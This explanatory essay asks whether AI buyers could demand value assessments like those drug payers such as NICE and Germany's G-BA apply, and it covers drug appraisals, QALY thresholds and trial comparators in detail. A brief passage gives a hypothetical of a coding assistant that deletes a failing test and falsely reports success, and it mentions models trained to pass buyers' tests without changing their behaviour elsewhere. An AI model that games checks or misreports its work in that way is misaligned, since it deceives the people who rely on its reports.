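# Could value assessments by purchasers and payers steer AI developers toward safer, verifiably beneficial systems?

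## Safety approval and value assessment as two separate gates

In many countries a new medicine must pass two decisions before patients can receive it at public expense. First, a regulator decides whether the manufacturer may sell it. This is the safety approval, though for drugs it also covers quality and effectiveness. Then the health system that would pay for the medicine, or a body that advises it, judges how much better the medicine is than the alternatives and what the improvement is worth. This value assessment acts as a second gate where nobody will buy or pay for a product without a favourable one. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the discipline of measuring the effects, costs and value of medical products to inform such decisions.

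Buyers of artificial intelligence, such as government agencies, hospitals and large firms, could similarly refuse to pay for an AI system until its maker had shown that it improves on what they already use and reliably does what they intend. AI developers would then have a commercial reason to produce this evidence, and perhaps to build systems that meet both requirements. Whether they would respond that way is an open question. Payers have a long record of making such demands of drug makers.

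### One drug, two answers

Donanemab, which Eli Lilly sells as Kisunla, is a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Patients receive it by infusion every four weeks. It clears the brain of beta-amyloid, a protein that many scientists believe causes the disease.

Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), licensed donanemab on 23 October 2024 and explained its decision in *Donanemab licensed for early stages of Alzheimer’s disease in adult patients* (2024). In the main trial, 860 people received the drug and 876 received a placebo. At week 76, the people on donanemab had declined 22% less, which the agency equates with a delay of 1.4 months. Among patients with low to medium levels of the brain protein tau, the slowing was 35%, or 4.4 months. Brain swelling and small bleeds appeared in 24.1% of treated patients without the gene variant ApoE4 (11.3%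 on placebo) and in 58.3% of treated patients with two copies of it (21.3% on placebo). The agency's advisers judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for people with no copy or one copy, but not for people with two. So the MHRA licensed the drug only for people with at most one copy, ruled it out for anyone on blood thinners, and required a central register of patients and a further safety study.

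Price plays no part in the decision to license a drug. A licence typically rests on quality, efficacy and safety, according to *Informed decision‐making*, a paper on statistical methods for drug trials. The paper describes licensing and payment as "two evidentiary hurdles".

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. In June 2025 its committee rejected donanemab for the same patients the licence covers. In *Donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025), the committee did not dispute the MHRA's licensing decision, and it accepted that people on the drug get worse more slowly than people on placebo. But it found the benefit "relatively small" and the cost of delivering the drug high, since each patient needs monthly hospital infusions and intensive monitoring for side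 effects. It also declined to fund the drug temporarily while more data came in, because it did not expect those data to settle the uncertainties.

The cost figures are public for a similar drug, Eisai's lecanemab, which regulators also licensed and NICE also rejected. In NICE's *Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025), the committee's preferred assumptions gave a cost of £93,769 for each extra year of life in full health, or its equivalent. The committee would have accepted about £20,000. Eisai pointed out that on some assumptions the drug might not be cost-effective even at a price of zero, because the infusions cost so much. Yet the same committee had already concluded, according to an earlier NICE consultation document, that lecanemab has a clinically significant effect. Paul Morgan, a dementia researcher at Cardiff University, told the Science Media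 Centre that the regulators had relied on trials showing a modest slowing of the disease, and that NICE took the same evidence and added an analysis of costs and benefits.

A payer may refuse a treatment that works because the money and staff it requires could displace other treatments that do patients more good. Helen Knight, NICE's director of medicines evaluation, gave this reason in Healthcare Management's *Alzheimer's drug benefits 'too small' to offer on NHS, NICE finds*. A regulator's approval takes nothing away from other patients' care, but a payer's does when its budget is limited. The size of the benefit also depends on the measure and the patients. Knight put the delay in moving from mild to moderate disease at four to six months, while the MHRA's figure for the whole trial population was 1.4 months.

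The English decision is not yet final. Appeal panels sat in January 2026 and upheld two of Eisai's complaints, according to NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026). Eisai had had too little time to answer the NHS's figures for infusion costs, and the committee had to reconsider how it valued carers' quality of life. Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reports that Lilly won on equivalent points and on two more, one of which was the committee's failure to consider the cost of unpaid care. The committee met for a fourth time on 8 July. Three weeks later, Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions as a basis for price talks but Lilly had not, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026). Denmark's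 Medicines Council declined on 25 November 2026 to recommend donanemab as standard treatment because of uncertainty about how far the drug delays decline and because of possible serious side effects, according to B.T.'s *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke Eli Lilly-medicin mod Alzheimers* (2026). So a value assessment can weigh safety again, and more strictly than a licence requires.

### Why the evidence for one decision may not serve the other

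Cost is the most obvious difference between the two decisions, but they also require different evidence. A comparator is what researchers test a new product against. Regulators often accept a placebo, which makes the result easier to interpret, while payers want to know how the product performs against what doctors already use. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* describes this contrast in general terms. The improvement over existing treatment is the product's added benefit. In the donanemab trial, both groups continued their usual treatment, so the comparison with placebo was fairly close to the one NICE needed. Other trials have no comparator. *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials* describes the case of selpercatinib, a lung cancer drug that won European approval on a trial in which every patient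 received it. The Federal Joint Committee, which decides what Germany's sick funds pay for, considered several comparators appropriate. Such a trial can persuade a regulator that a drug works, but it doesn't show a payer how much better the drug works than the alternatives.

An endpoint is the outcome that a study measures. In the donanemab trial, it was the change in a score that combines memory, thinking and the ability to manage daily tasks. A surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome that matters, usually because it shows up sooner. A cancer trial might measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether the patient recovers. For Alzheimer's drugs, the obvious surrogate is the amount of amyloid in the brain, but the MHRA's account of donanemab shows that it can mislead. Patients with two copies of ApoE4, the group the drug harmed most, also lost amyloid, though somewhat less than the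 others, but their decline did not slow significantly. Brain scans alone would have suggested that the drug worked for them.

Payers differ in which evidence they accept. Cancer trials often report how long patients live before their disease worsens. Germany's committee has treated that measure as a surrogate and disregarded it, while its French counterpart considered it for the blood cancer drug obinutuzumab, according to *Leveraging EUnetHTA’s conceptual framework to compare HTA decision drivers*. The German committee also holds that regulators' choices of comparator and endpoint do not bind it. *Comparison of post-authorisation measures from regulatory authorities with additional evidence requirements* found that, in the first three and a half years of Germany's present system, about 80% of the committee's requests for further data went beyond what the European regulator had asked for.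 A company that designs its trials only to win a licence can therefore end up without the evidence a payer requires.

### The chain from a buyer's demand to a safer system

Applying this to AI requires distinguishing purchasers from payers and developers from deployers. A purchaser buys a product for its own use, as a city council does when it licenses a chatbot for its staff. A payer pays for products that others use, as the NHS does with drugs, or as a public insurer would if it reimbursed hospitals for each scan that an AI program reads. A developer trains the AI model, as Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer builds the model into a product, such as a tool for searching contracts, or uses it in its own work. A buyer often deals only with the deployer, even though many of the properties the buyer cares about come from the developer's training.

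One of those properties is alignment, the degree to which a system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A well-aligned coding assistant that cannot repair a fault in a program reports the failure, while a badly aligned one might delete the test that exposes the fault and claim that everything works. A count of how often an assistant does this, over many tasks that give it the chance, is alignment-relevant evidence, meaning evidence about whether a system cheats, deceives, exceeds its authority or resists oversight. The share of faults it repairs is evidence of ability. A buyer who looks only at repair rates may even prefer the badly aligned assistant if deleted tests are counted as repairs.

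For value assessments to make AI safer, five things have to be true:

1. Buyers demand evidence that a system is safe and beneficial.
2. They can judge the evidence, or can call on people who can.
3. Payment depends on that judgement, so that poor evidence costs the developer a sale or lowers the price.
4. The developer gains by producing the evidence, even after counting the expense and the option of selling to less demanding customers.
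5. The evidence tracks real safety and benefit, so that a developer who improves its results has also improved its system.

The chain fails if any step fails. A hospital may ask for test results but have no staff who can interpret them. An agency may understand the results but buy the system regardless of them because its employees already depend on it. Or a developer may train a model to pass the test buyers prefer without changing how it behaves elsewhere, which is the amyloid problem again. As a rough illustration, if each of the five steps independently had an 80% chance of working, all five would work only about a third of the time.

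The donanemab appraisal shows most of the chain at work on a small scale. NICE's outside reviewers asked Lilly to combine the results of its two trials. Lilly declined, arguing that the trials differed too much. The committee concluded that Lilly should explore combining them, and Lilly presented a combined analysis at the next meeting. The reviewers said it looked like simple pooling of the data and lacked the proper weighting. Lilly had a reason to respond to NICE's demands because the NHS is the main payer for treating the about 80,000 people in England diagnosed with mild dementia from Alzheimer's disease.

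### The AI Now Institute's comparison of drugs and AI

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) compares AI oversight with the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs. The institute, a policy research organisation, drew on a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. It noted in an earlier memo that the participants did not always agree.

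The institute's main criticism is that AI policy has focused on risk and neglected efficacy, meaning whether a system works at all. It argues that every AI system will do some harm, so regulators have to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harm, and they can't do that without evidence of specific benefits. It considers red-teaming, the industry practice of having testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, a poor substitute for that evidence because red-teaming looks only for vulnerabilities and the company chooses the methods and measures.

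Drug regulators require evidence of efficacy before they license a drug. The US Congress gave the FDA this task in 1962, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in other countries. Payers can therefore base their value assessments on evidence that regulators have already required. NICE, for example, assessed donanemab using the trial that Lilly had run and submitted to the MHRA, rather than commissioning its own. The institute wrote in 2024 that AI companies faced no comparable gate to the market, and the voluntary US framework of 2026 for early government access to models changes that only in part. Buyers of AI who wanted a value assessment would often have a harder job than drug payers, because they would have to demand the basic evidence of efficacy as well as the comparison with existing options.

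The AI Now Institute also notes that doctors can decline to recommend a drug and insurers can decline to cover it, which has provided a second check where the FDA was not rigorous enough. AI has no equivalent check. Doctors have a duty to act in their patients' interest, but the institute finds no similar professional obligation among those who choose AI systems. Smaller companies also tend to depend on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing infrastructure, with little dependence in the other direction. And organisations that buy AI often use it on other people, as when employers use it on workers, banks on customers and police on suspects. Such a buyer may be satisfied with a system that treats those people badly.

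External harm falls on people other than the buyer and the seller, so a buyer's value assessment can leave it out. Drug payers' assessments have a mild version of this problem, because whose costs and benefits count depends on the payer's rules. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, has estimated that patients and their families bear two-thirds of the annual cost of dementia. But NICE's committee removed private care costs from its model of lecanemab because, under its rules, only costs to the NHS and public social services count.

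The institute's doubts are greatest about base models, the general-purpose systems on which deployers build their products. It argues that FDA-style review suits finished applications, where a reviewer can check safety and effectiveness for a definite use. For base models, the difficulties are "potentially intractable" because nobody knows the full range of uses, so nobody can list the possible harms in advance and test for them. Donanemab's licence specifies a disease, a stage of it and a genetic profile, while the makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims that specific. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for base models.

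This objection matters less for a purchaser than for a regulator. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters does not need to know everything the model might do. It can compare the model's letters with those its doctors write now, using an endpoint such as the number of errors that reach the patient's family doctor. A value assessment therefore avoids much of the difficulty in judging benefit in a particular use, but not in judging alignment. A model that writes careful letters may still behave differently when another customer gives it control of a payment system, and nothing in the letters would reveal this, so the hospital would have to rely on what the developer discloses. The institute therefore demands, at a minimum, clear documentation of base models, including their training data, so that evaluators of the applications have something to work from.

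## How drug payers judge value and why they began to

Until the 1990s, drug companies seldom had to show that a newly licensed drug was worth its price. Regulators checked quality, safety and efficacy, and public insurers generally paid for what doctors prescribed. Then health costs rose, and some governments began to ask for proof of value for money as well. Drug companies came to call this the "fourth hurdle". Taylor, Drummond and colleagues (2004), in *Inclusion of cost effectiveness in licensing requirements of new drugs*, trace it to Australia.

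### Where the demand came from

Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme subsidises prescription drugs. Its stated purpose is to give Australians the medicines they need at a cost that they and the community can afford. Since 1993 it has required manufacturers to supply economic evidence before it will subsidise a new drug. An advisory committee scrutinises the manufacturer's case and then advises the health minister. Besides cost-effectiveness, the committee considers whether other treatments exist and how much the company has invested in primary research. According to *Comparative Effectiveness Research and Evidence-Based Health Policy* (Chalkidou, Tunis and colleagues, 2009), the committee prefers trials that compare the new drug directly with its main rival, although it sets no minimum standard.

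According to Chalkidou and colleagues, the British government set up NICE in 1999 to reduce differences in practice across the health service, speed up the use of new technologies and improve efficiency. Its job was therefore to bring good treatments into use as well as to keep out those that were poor value. Other countries copied the model. Singapore at first called its assessment body a "mini-NICE", as NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, recalled in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026).

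Germany began assessing the value of new drugs because of their prices. Its statutory sick funds, which insure about 90% of the population, had to pay for a new drug as soon as a regulator approved it, and until 2011 the company alone set the price. Many new drugs were expensive but no better than established ones, according to *Early benefit assessment of new drugs*. The Act on the Reform of the Market for Medicinal Products (AMNOG), which took effect on 1 January 2011, requires each new drug to be compared with existing treatment, and the result helps determine the price.

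The United States has no equivalent national process, though it has tried to build parts of one. Between 1975 and 1989 it created four bodies to assess health technologies, and most of them had closed by 2009. One that remained, the Agency for Healthcare Policy and Research, lost the word "policy" from its name. A 2009 stimulus law provided $1.1 billion for research comparing treatments, but left open whether anyone should use the results, or the costs, to decide what insurers cover. Benger told peers in June 2026 that the US still had no real government-run assessment process, and he blamed this for its high drug prices. Other features of American healthcare probably contribute too, such as the many separate insurers that bargain with drug companies.

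Chalkidou and colleagues quote US health officials who said in 2003 that the National Institutes of Health and the medical products industry fund most American clinical research, and that neither has answering decision-makers' questions as its primary mission. Payers in every country have this problem. Unless they insist on it, others have little reason to compare a new treatment with existing ones.

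### England puts a price on health

NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to compare very different uses of money, such as a cancer drug, a hip replacement and a talking therapy. One QALY is a year of life in full health. Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying the time a patient spends in a state of health by a weight for the quality of that state, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Four years at a weight of 0.5 make two QALYs. A drug that raises a patient's weight from 0.6 to 0.7 for five years adds 0.5 QALY, and so does a drug that gives a patient six more months in full health. The weights come from surveys in which thousands of members of the public judge how good or bad different states of health would be (NICE, 2025).

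The next step is to divide the extra cost of the drug by the QALYs it adds, both measured against current treatment. A drug that costs £10,000 more than current treatment and adds 0.5 QALY costs £20,000 per QALY gained. NICE compares this figure with a threshold, the most that the health service should normally pay for one QALY. The same comparison can be written in pounds:

Net benefit = threshold × QALYs gained − extra cost

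At a threshold of £25,000, this drug has a net benefit of £2,500 per patient (25,000 × 0.5 − 10,000). If the net benefit is negative, the drug costs too much for what it does. The extra cost includes infusions, scans and hospital time as well as the drug's price, minus any savings, so lecanemab might have a negative net benefit even at a price of zero.

The threshold is meant to reflect the health that other patients lose when the NHS spends part of its limited budget on a new drug, which health economists call the opportunity cost. Charlton, Lomas and Mitchell (2022), in *NICE's new methods*, defend the approach as fair because it gives weight to the patients who lose care as well as to those who want the new drug. In 2016, NICE rejected the cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi, which would have cost £200,000 to £350,000 per QALY. Benger told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that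 such decisions are fair to the whole population but feel "very unfair" to the person who goes without.

The standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how committees used the previous range of £20,000 to £30,000. A drug below the lower figure should normally pass. Between the two figures, the committee also considers factors such as the uncertainty of the evidence and how innovative the drug is. A drug above the upper figure is not cost-effective. There are several exceptions. For severe diseases, committees can multiply the health gained by 1.2 or 1.7, which lets the NHS pay 20% or 70% more. For ultra-rare diseases, the range is £100,000 to £300,000, according to NICE.

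An appraisal starts when the company submits its evidence and an economic model. NICE asks every company to include an analysis using a standard set of methods, the reference case, so that committees can compare results across drugs. Outside reviewers check the submission. An independent committee, which includes lay members, then meets and publishes a draft recommendation, and anyone with an interest can comment. The committee meets again to consider the comments, and companies and patient groups can appeal against its final decision, as Eisai and Lilly did. Meanwhile, the company and the NHS can negotiate a discount, so NICE may still recommend a drug that is too expensive at its list price. If NICE recommends the drug, the NHS must fund it, usually within three months.

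NICE accepts a fairly wide range of evidence. *Requirements for benefit assessment in Germany and England* (Ivandic, 2014) found that it would consider studies without random assignment, as well as surrogate endpoints that were reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It also expects companies to model what happens after a trial ends and to test how much their results depend on their assumptions. NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, or about 70 a year, but the possibility of rejection gives the NHS its bargaining power over price.

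### Does the QALY undervalue disabled people?

Suppose that a drug gives ten more years of life to two people with the same fatal illness. One is otherwise in full health and gains ten QALYs, while the other has a lifelong disability that the public weighted at 0.7 in the survey and gains seven. At £25,000 per QALY, a payer would spend up to £250,000 extra on the first person but only £175,000 on the second. Disability advocates object that this treats a year of a disabled person's life as worth less than a year of anyone else's. They also distrust the weights, because most of the public have never lived with the conditions they judge, and people who have often rate their own lives higher. The US Congress accepted much of this argument and in 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage.

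Defenders reply that the QALY measures a change in health, not the worth of a person. A treatment that relieves a disabling condition can score highly because the patient has more to gain. If a drug lifts someone from 0.4 to 0.8 for ten years, it adds four QALYs, while a measure that counted only years of survival would show no benefit. NICE also decides whether to fund a drug for everyone with a given condition rather than ranking individual patients, so in the earlier example both people would get the drug or neither would. Its committees can adjust for severe disease and for inequality, as they recently did for sickle cell disease, and their lay members can point out benefits that the questionnaires miss. Benger called the QALY the "least worst" of the available measures.

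This reply works well for drugs that improve the quality of life but less well for drugs that only prolong life, since a drug for a disabling disease supports a lower price than an equally effective drug for people who are otherwise healthy. One proposed remedy is to count every added year of life at full weight, whatever the patient's health. But a drug that gives people ten years in constant pain would then score the same as one that gives them ten good years. The disagreement is about whether that difference should affect what a payer is willing to spend.

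### What better evidence is worth to a manufacturer

Under the threshold, the price a payer will accept depends on the evidence for a drug's benefit as well as on the benefit itself. At £25,000 per QALY, a drug that adds 0.5 QALY justifies an extra cost of up to £12,500 per patient. If the evidence shows a gain of only 0.3 QALY, the limit falls to £7,500. Proof of the larger gain is therefore worth £5,000 per patient to the manufacturer, or £50 million across 10,000 patients, which would pay for a substantial trial.

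But a trial can also show that a drug works less well than the payer assumed. Suppose the payer will credit the drug with 0.3 QALY without another trial, and that another trial would show a gain of either 0.5 or 0.1. A good result would raise the supportable extra cost by £5,000, and a bad one would lower it by £5,000. A company that privately puts the chance of a good result at 70% expects to gain £2,000 per patient from the trial, before paying for it. A company that puts the chance at 30% expects to lose £2,000, so it does better by not running the trial. As a result, the payer has the least evidence about the drugs whose makers have the most reason to doubt them.

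The payer can change this by deciding what to assume when evidence is missing. If it credits an untested drug with only 0.1 QALY, the pessimistic company has nothing to lose from a trial except its cost, and it has a 30% chance of gaining £10,000 per patient, so its expected gain is now £3,000 per patient. But some good drugs are hard to test, especially those for rare diseases, and such a low assumption could keep them from patients.

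NICE applies a mild version of this penalty, less severe than Germany's, through its range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A drug that adds 0.5 QALY can justify an extra cost of £17,500 at the top of the range and £12,500 at the bottom. If weak evidence leads the committee to insist on the lower figure, the company can lose up to £5,000 per patient, even when the committee accepts its best estimate of the benefit.

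### Germany grades the added benefit

Two bodies share the German assessment. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) usually analyses the evidence, and the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) makes the decision. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The G-BA determines the appropriate comparator. This treatment has to fit accepted medical knowledge, and preferably has a record in practice and in trials that measured real outcomes. If several treatments qualify, the company may choose among them. It can ask the G-BA for advice before it starts its large final trials.
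2. The company launches the drug and submits a dossier. The sick funds pay from the day of approval, and the company alone sets the price for the first six months, according to IQWiG's *Drug approval and early benefit assessment in Germany*.
3. IQWiG assesses the dossier and publishes a report. Companies, doctors and other experts have three weeks to comment, and the G-BA may also hold a hearing.
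4. The G-BA grades the added benefit and states how certain it is.
5. The national association of sick funds negotiates a price with the company. If they cannot agree, an arbitration board sets one.

Ivandic put the main part of the dossier at more than 300 pages, with thousands of pages of appendices. The company must search trial registries as well as published papers to find unpublished and abandoned studies. It must also put all the information the assessment relies on in the public part. If the dossier is incomplete, the G-BA treats the added benefit as unproven, so a company cannot gain by omitting an unfavorable result or keeping it confidential, at least if the omission is discovered. The G-BA can also demand further studies and set a deadline for them.

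The endpoints have to matter to patients, which in practice means survival, symptoms and complications, and quality of life. The G-BA then places the drug in one of six categories: major, considerable, minor or non-quantifiable added benefit; no proven added benefit; or less benefit than the comparator.

To distinguish the top three grades, IQWiG looks at the margin of error as well as the average result. Under its *EAB methods* (2024), the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, has to fall below a threshold for the grade. Suppose the threshold for a major benefit is a relative risk of death of 0.85, meaning 15% fewer deaths than with the comparator. A small trial that finds a relative risk of 0.75, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.94, misses the grade because the true effect could be as weak as 0.94. A trial about five times as large might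 find the same 0.75 with an interval from 0.68 to 0.83, and would reach the grade. The company can therefore earn a better grade for the same drug by measuring its effect more precisely.

On 17 July 2025, for example, the committee assessed lazertinib combined with amivantamab as a first treatment for adults with advanced lung cancer and certain mutations. It had named two comparators, osimertinib and, for one of the mutations, afatinib. It found a "hint for a minor additional benefit" over osimertinib (G-BA, 2025). "Minor" describes the size of the benefit, and "hint" is the weakest of three levels of certainty.

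The grade then shapes the price negotiation, which starts from the comparator's cost. Suppose the comparator costs €30,000 a year and the company launched its drug at €60,000. If the G-BA finds no added benefit, the new drug should as a rule cost no more than €30,000. If it finds an added benefit, the two sides bargain over a premium. A higher grade strengthens the company's case for a larger premium, but no formula sets the amount. Some drugs skip the negotiation because they belong to a group of similar medicines for which the sick funds pay a fixed amount.

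Germany does not have a second gate in the strict sense, because the sick funds pay for new drugs from the start. An unfavourable assessment there cuts the price, whereas in England it can keep the drug out of the NHS. German patients get new drugs sooner, but the sick funds risk overpaying for six months. In England, patients bear more of the risk because they have to wait for NICE to decide.

The German method may also be easier to apply outside medicine because, unlike the English one, it doesn't require a common unit of benefit, like the QALY, with an agreed price. A buyer of AI would need only a comparator (such as the letters doctors write now), a few outcomes that matter to the people affected, and a rule for grading the difference. The buyer would still have to decide how much to pay for each grade.

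### A trade agreement raises the English threshold

On 1 December 2025 the UK and US governments announced an agreement on medicine prices. The US had complained that American patients pay far more than Europeans for the same drugs and so carry most of the cost of developing them. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called this a forced subsidy in his office's announcement, *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* (2025). Britain feared US tariffs on its drug exports, which were worth more than £5 billion in 2024, and wanted companies to keep investing in the country.

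The full text appeared the following April as USTR's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026). Britain agreed to raise the net price the NHS pays for new medicines by 25%. To do this, it would lift NICE's threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY and adopt a new set of quality-of-life weights. It would also raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% of national income to 0.6% by 2036 and cap the rebates companies pay to the NHS. It promised not to recover the money through larger discounts or tighter limits on use. In return, the US agreed to impose no new tariffs on British medicines until January 2029, provided the major British companies keep to separate pricing agreements with Washington.

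NICE had used the old range for more than 20 years and could not change it alone. NICE says it needed a direction from the health secretary, who first needed new regulations granting the power to give one. Ministers took that power in March 2026, and the new range now applies to new and ongoing appraisals. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, health economists at the Office of Health Economics accept that elected ministers arguably should set the figure, since it reflects how much society wants to spend on health and on other goals. But they ask whether any evidence supported the new numbers, and they want safeguards against ministers interfering in how NICE applies them.

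The committees still judge the evidence for each drug as they did before, but the NHS now pays more for the same result. At the lower end of the threshold range, a drug that adds 0.5 QALY used to justify an extra cost of £10,000 and now justifies £12,500. The reward for proving a gain of 0.5 QALY instead of 0.3 has also risen, from £4,000 to £5,000 per patient. The higher threshold therefore gives companies somewhat more reason to run good trials, but the NHS pays more for every new drug to provide that incentive.

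NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year. Benger gave the example of givinostat, for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which NICE would very likely have rejected under the old range. In September 2026 NICE also approved the breast cancer drug Enhertu, which it had rejected two years earlier, because of a new price deal and the higher threshold, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal* (2026). The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). ABPI also argues that the rise was overdue, because inflation since 1999 would have raised the average threshold to £48,300.

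That argument depends on the original figure being right. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, published in the medical journal The BMJ in July 2026, Cross, Claxton and Hill say they think it was already too high. They cite an estimate that the medicines NICE approved between 2000 and 2020 produced 3.75 million healthy years of life, while the same money could have produced five million elsewhere in the NHS. They expect the agreement mainly to raise the price of drugs that patients would have received anyway, because NICE already approved more than 90% of medicines.

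Estimates of the agreement's cost differ widely. In a letter from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), the science minister Patrick Vallance put it at about £1 billion in England over three years. Cross and colleagues put it at £44.7 billion by the end of 2036, mostly because they cover a longer period and assume that Britain meets the target of 0.6% of national income. They calculate that if the NHS had to pay for the agreement from its existing budget, the resulting cuts to other care would cause about 229,000 additional deaths by 2036. This figure does not subtract the lives that the additional medicines might save, and it would be lower if the NHS budget grew.

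The value of what Britain received is also in dispute. Cross and colleagues say a US Supreme Court ruling cut the threatened tariff from 100% to 10%. But Narayan (2026) told Parliament in an April ministerial statement that the US had just announced tariffs of up to 100% on patented medicines, from which the agreement exempts Britain.

The government had not published its own assessment of the costs and benefits by July, and Benger had not seen it when peers questioned him in June. So ministers had changed the payer's rule without publishing the kind of analysis that NICE requires from a company for a single drug. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, to examine whether the agreement offers value for money (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

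NICE is one of the most respected assessment bodies in the world, and the health service it serves has a single national budget. Even so, the US government, which wanted higher prices, got NICE's threshold raised by threatening tariffs on British drug exports. Either side can end the arrangement with six months' notice, but Britain would then risk the tariffs again. Greer said the US was reviewing the drug prices of many other trading partners and hoped they would follow Britain's example.

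## Whether payers' demands changed drug trials

Payers' demands were meant to make drug companies test new drugs more often against the treatments patients already receive. In Europe, by the most comprehensive measure, companies do so less often now than in 2011, when Germany began to demand it for every new drug.

### A falling share of useful comparisons

The measure comes from *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, which four researchers in Zurich published in November 2026. They started with every new drug that the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, approved from 2011 to 2024 and checked whether the company's trials had used a comparator that Germany's G-BA considered appropriate. The G-BA often divides a drug's patients into groups, for example by mutation or earlier treatment, and names a comparator for each, so the researchers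 checked each group separately. They had to exclude drugs for which the G-BA had named no comparator, including most drugs for rare diseases. That left 301 drugs with 321 approved uses.

For 58% of these uses, the company had tested the drug against an appropriate comparator in at least one group of patients. For another 27%, it had used a comparator that the G-BA did not accept. The remaining 15% had only single-arm trials, in which every patient receives the new drug. Only 36% of uses had an appropriate comparison for every group of patients.

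The share with an appropriate comparator halved over the period:

| Best comparison available | Approvals in 2011–2012 | Approvals in 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate comparator | 78% | 39% |
| Inappropriate comparator | 19% | 36% |
| No comparator | 3% | 25% |

The two columns cover only 32 and 36 uses, so the percentages are imprecise. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall in appropriate comparisons or the rise in single-arm trials, and both changes remain after the researchers adjust for disease type and approval route. The increase in inappropriate comparators could be due to chance.

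Trial design clearly depends on the regulator's requirements. The EMA can grant conditional approval on less complete evidence, and 68% of the uses it approved this way had only single-arm trials, compared with 7% under standard approval. Trial design also depends on the disease. All eight prostate cancer drugs had an appropriate comparison, but only one of 14 lymphoma drugs did.

Earlier studies found a higher share of appropriate comparators than the Zurich team did. They looked only at cancer drugs, covered earlier years, and relied on their authors' own judgement of each comparator. The Zurich team used the G-BA's judgement instead, and another country's assessors might accept a comparator that the G-BA rejects.

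### A poor drug or a missing trial

The German institute IQWiG reviewed its first 216 drug assessments, from 2011 to 2017. Beate Wieseler, who heads its drug assessment department, published the results with colleagues as *New drugs* (2019). The institute had found a major or considerable added benefit in 54 cases and a minor or unquantifiable one in 35. In two cases the new drug was worse than standard care, and in the other 125 the company had not proved any added benefit. Of the 89 drugs with some added benefit, 37 helped only part of the patient population, according to Fierce Pharma's *True innovation or just later to market*.

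More than half of the new drugs were rated "not proven", but 64 of these 125 had no study comparing them with standard care, as Mezher (2019) reported in *German Study Finds Most New Drugs Fail to Improve*. Some of the others had been compared with an unsuitable treatment, such as one not approved for those patients. The rest had a suitable study that found no clear advantage, which was less common, according to IQWiG's *Early benefit assessment reveals weaknesses in the development of new drugs* (2019). A "not proven" rating therefore more often means that suitable evidence was missing than that a suitable study found no clear advantage.

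German price rules treat a drug with no comparative trial the same as one whose trial showed no added benefit, so a company usually has little to lose by running a trial, apart from the expense. Yet companies had no such trial in about 30% of the 216 assessments. Some of the gaps were in common diseases. Only four of 24 diabetes drugs and one of 18 drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions had a proven added benefit. Wieseler and colleagues think this is because regulators still accept placebo trials for these drugs.

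In its final verdicts, the G-BA found no added benefit in 115 cases, compared with IQWiG's 125. It rated only one drug a major improvement, the top grade, whereas IQWiG had given 21 drugs that rating.

Results have worsened since. Tomeczkowski, Müller and colleagues analysed all the German assessments from July 2011 to July 2026 for *FIFTEEN YEARS OF GERMAN HTA (AMNOG)*, a conference paper. The share of company submissions that ended with no added benefit rose from about 53% up to 2019 to 64% since 2020. IQWiG's *Methods for determining the extent of added benefit of new drugs* (2024) covers 667 assessments from 2011 to 2022. The institute could grade the size of an effect on at least one outcome in only 239 of them, and more than three-quarters of the outcomes it graded came from cancer drugs.

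Companies can sometimes get a good result without a comparative trial. *Results of health technology assessments of orphan drugs in Germany* explains that German law treats a rare-disease drug as having an added benefit once the EU approves it. If the G-BA cannot say how large the benefit is, it grades the benefit "non-quantifiable". *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation* looked at 123 German assessments of drugs that had reached the market on single-arm trials. In 64%, the company had not proved any added benefit, but 30% received the "non-quantifiable" grade, which often helps a company in price talks. The rule for rare diseases probably accounts for some of these grades.

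### How a demand reaches a trial's design

By the time a company submits its evidence to a payer, its large trials are usually over. A payer can influence their design only if the company knows several years ahead what the payer will want. Assessment bodies therefore offer early advice, usually for a fee. A company can consult one country's assessors, several countries' assessors together, or assessors and the regulator at the same meeting. The advice does not bind either side.

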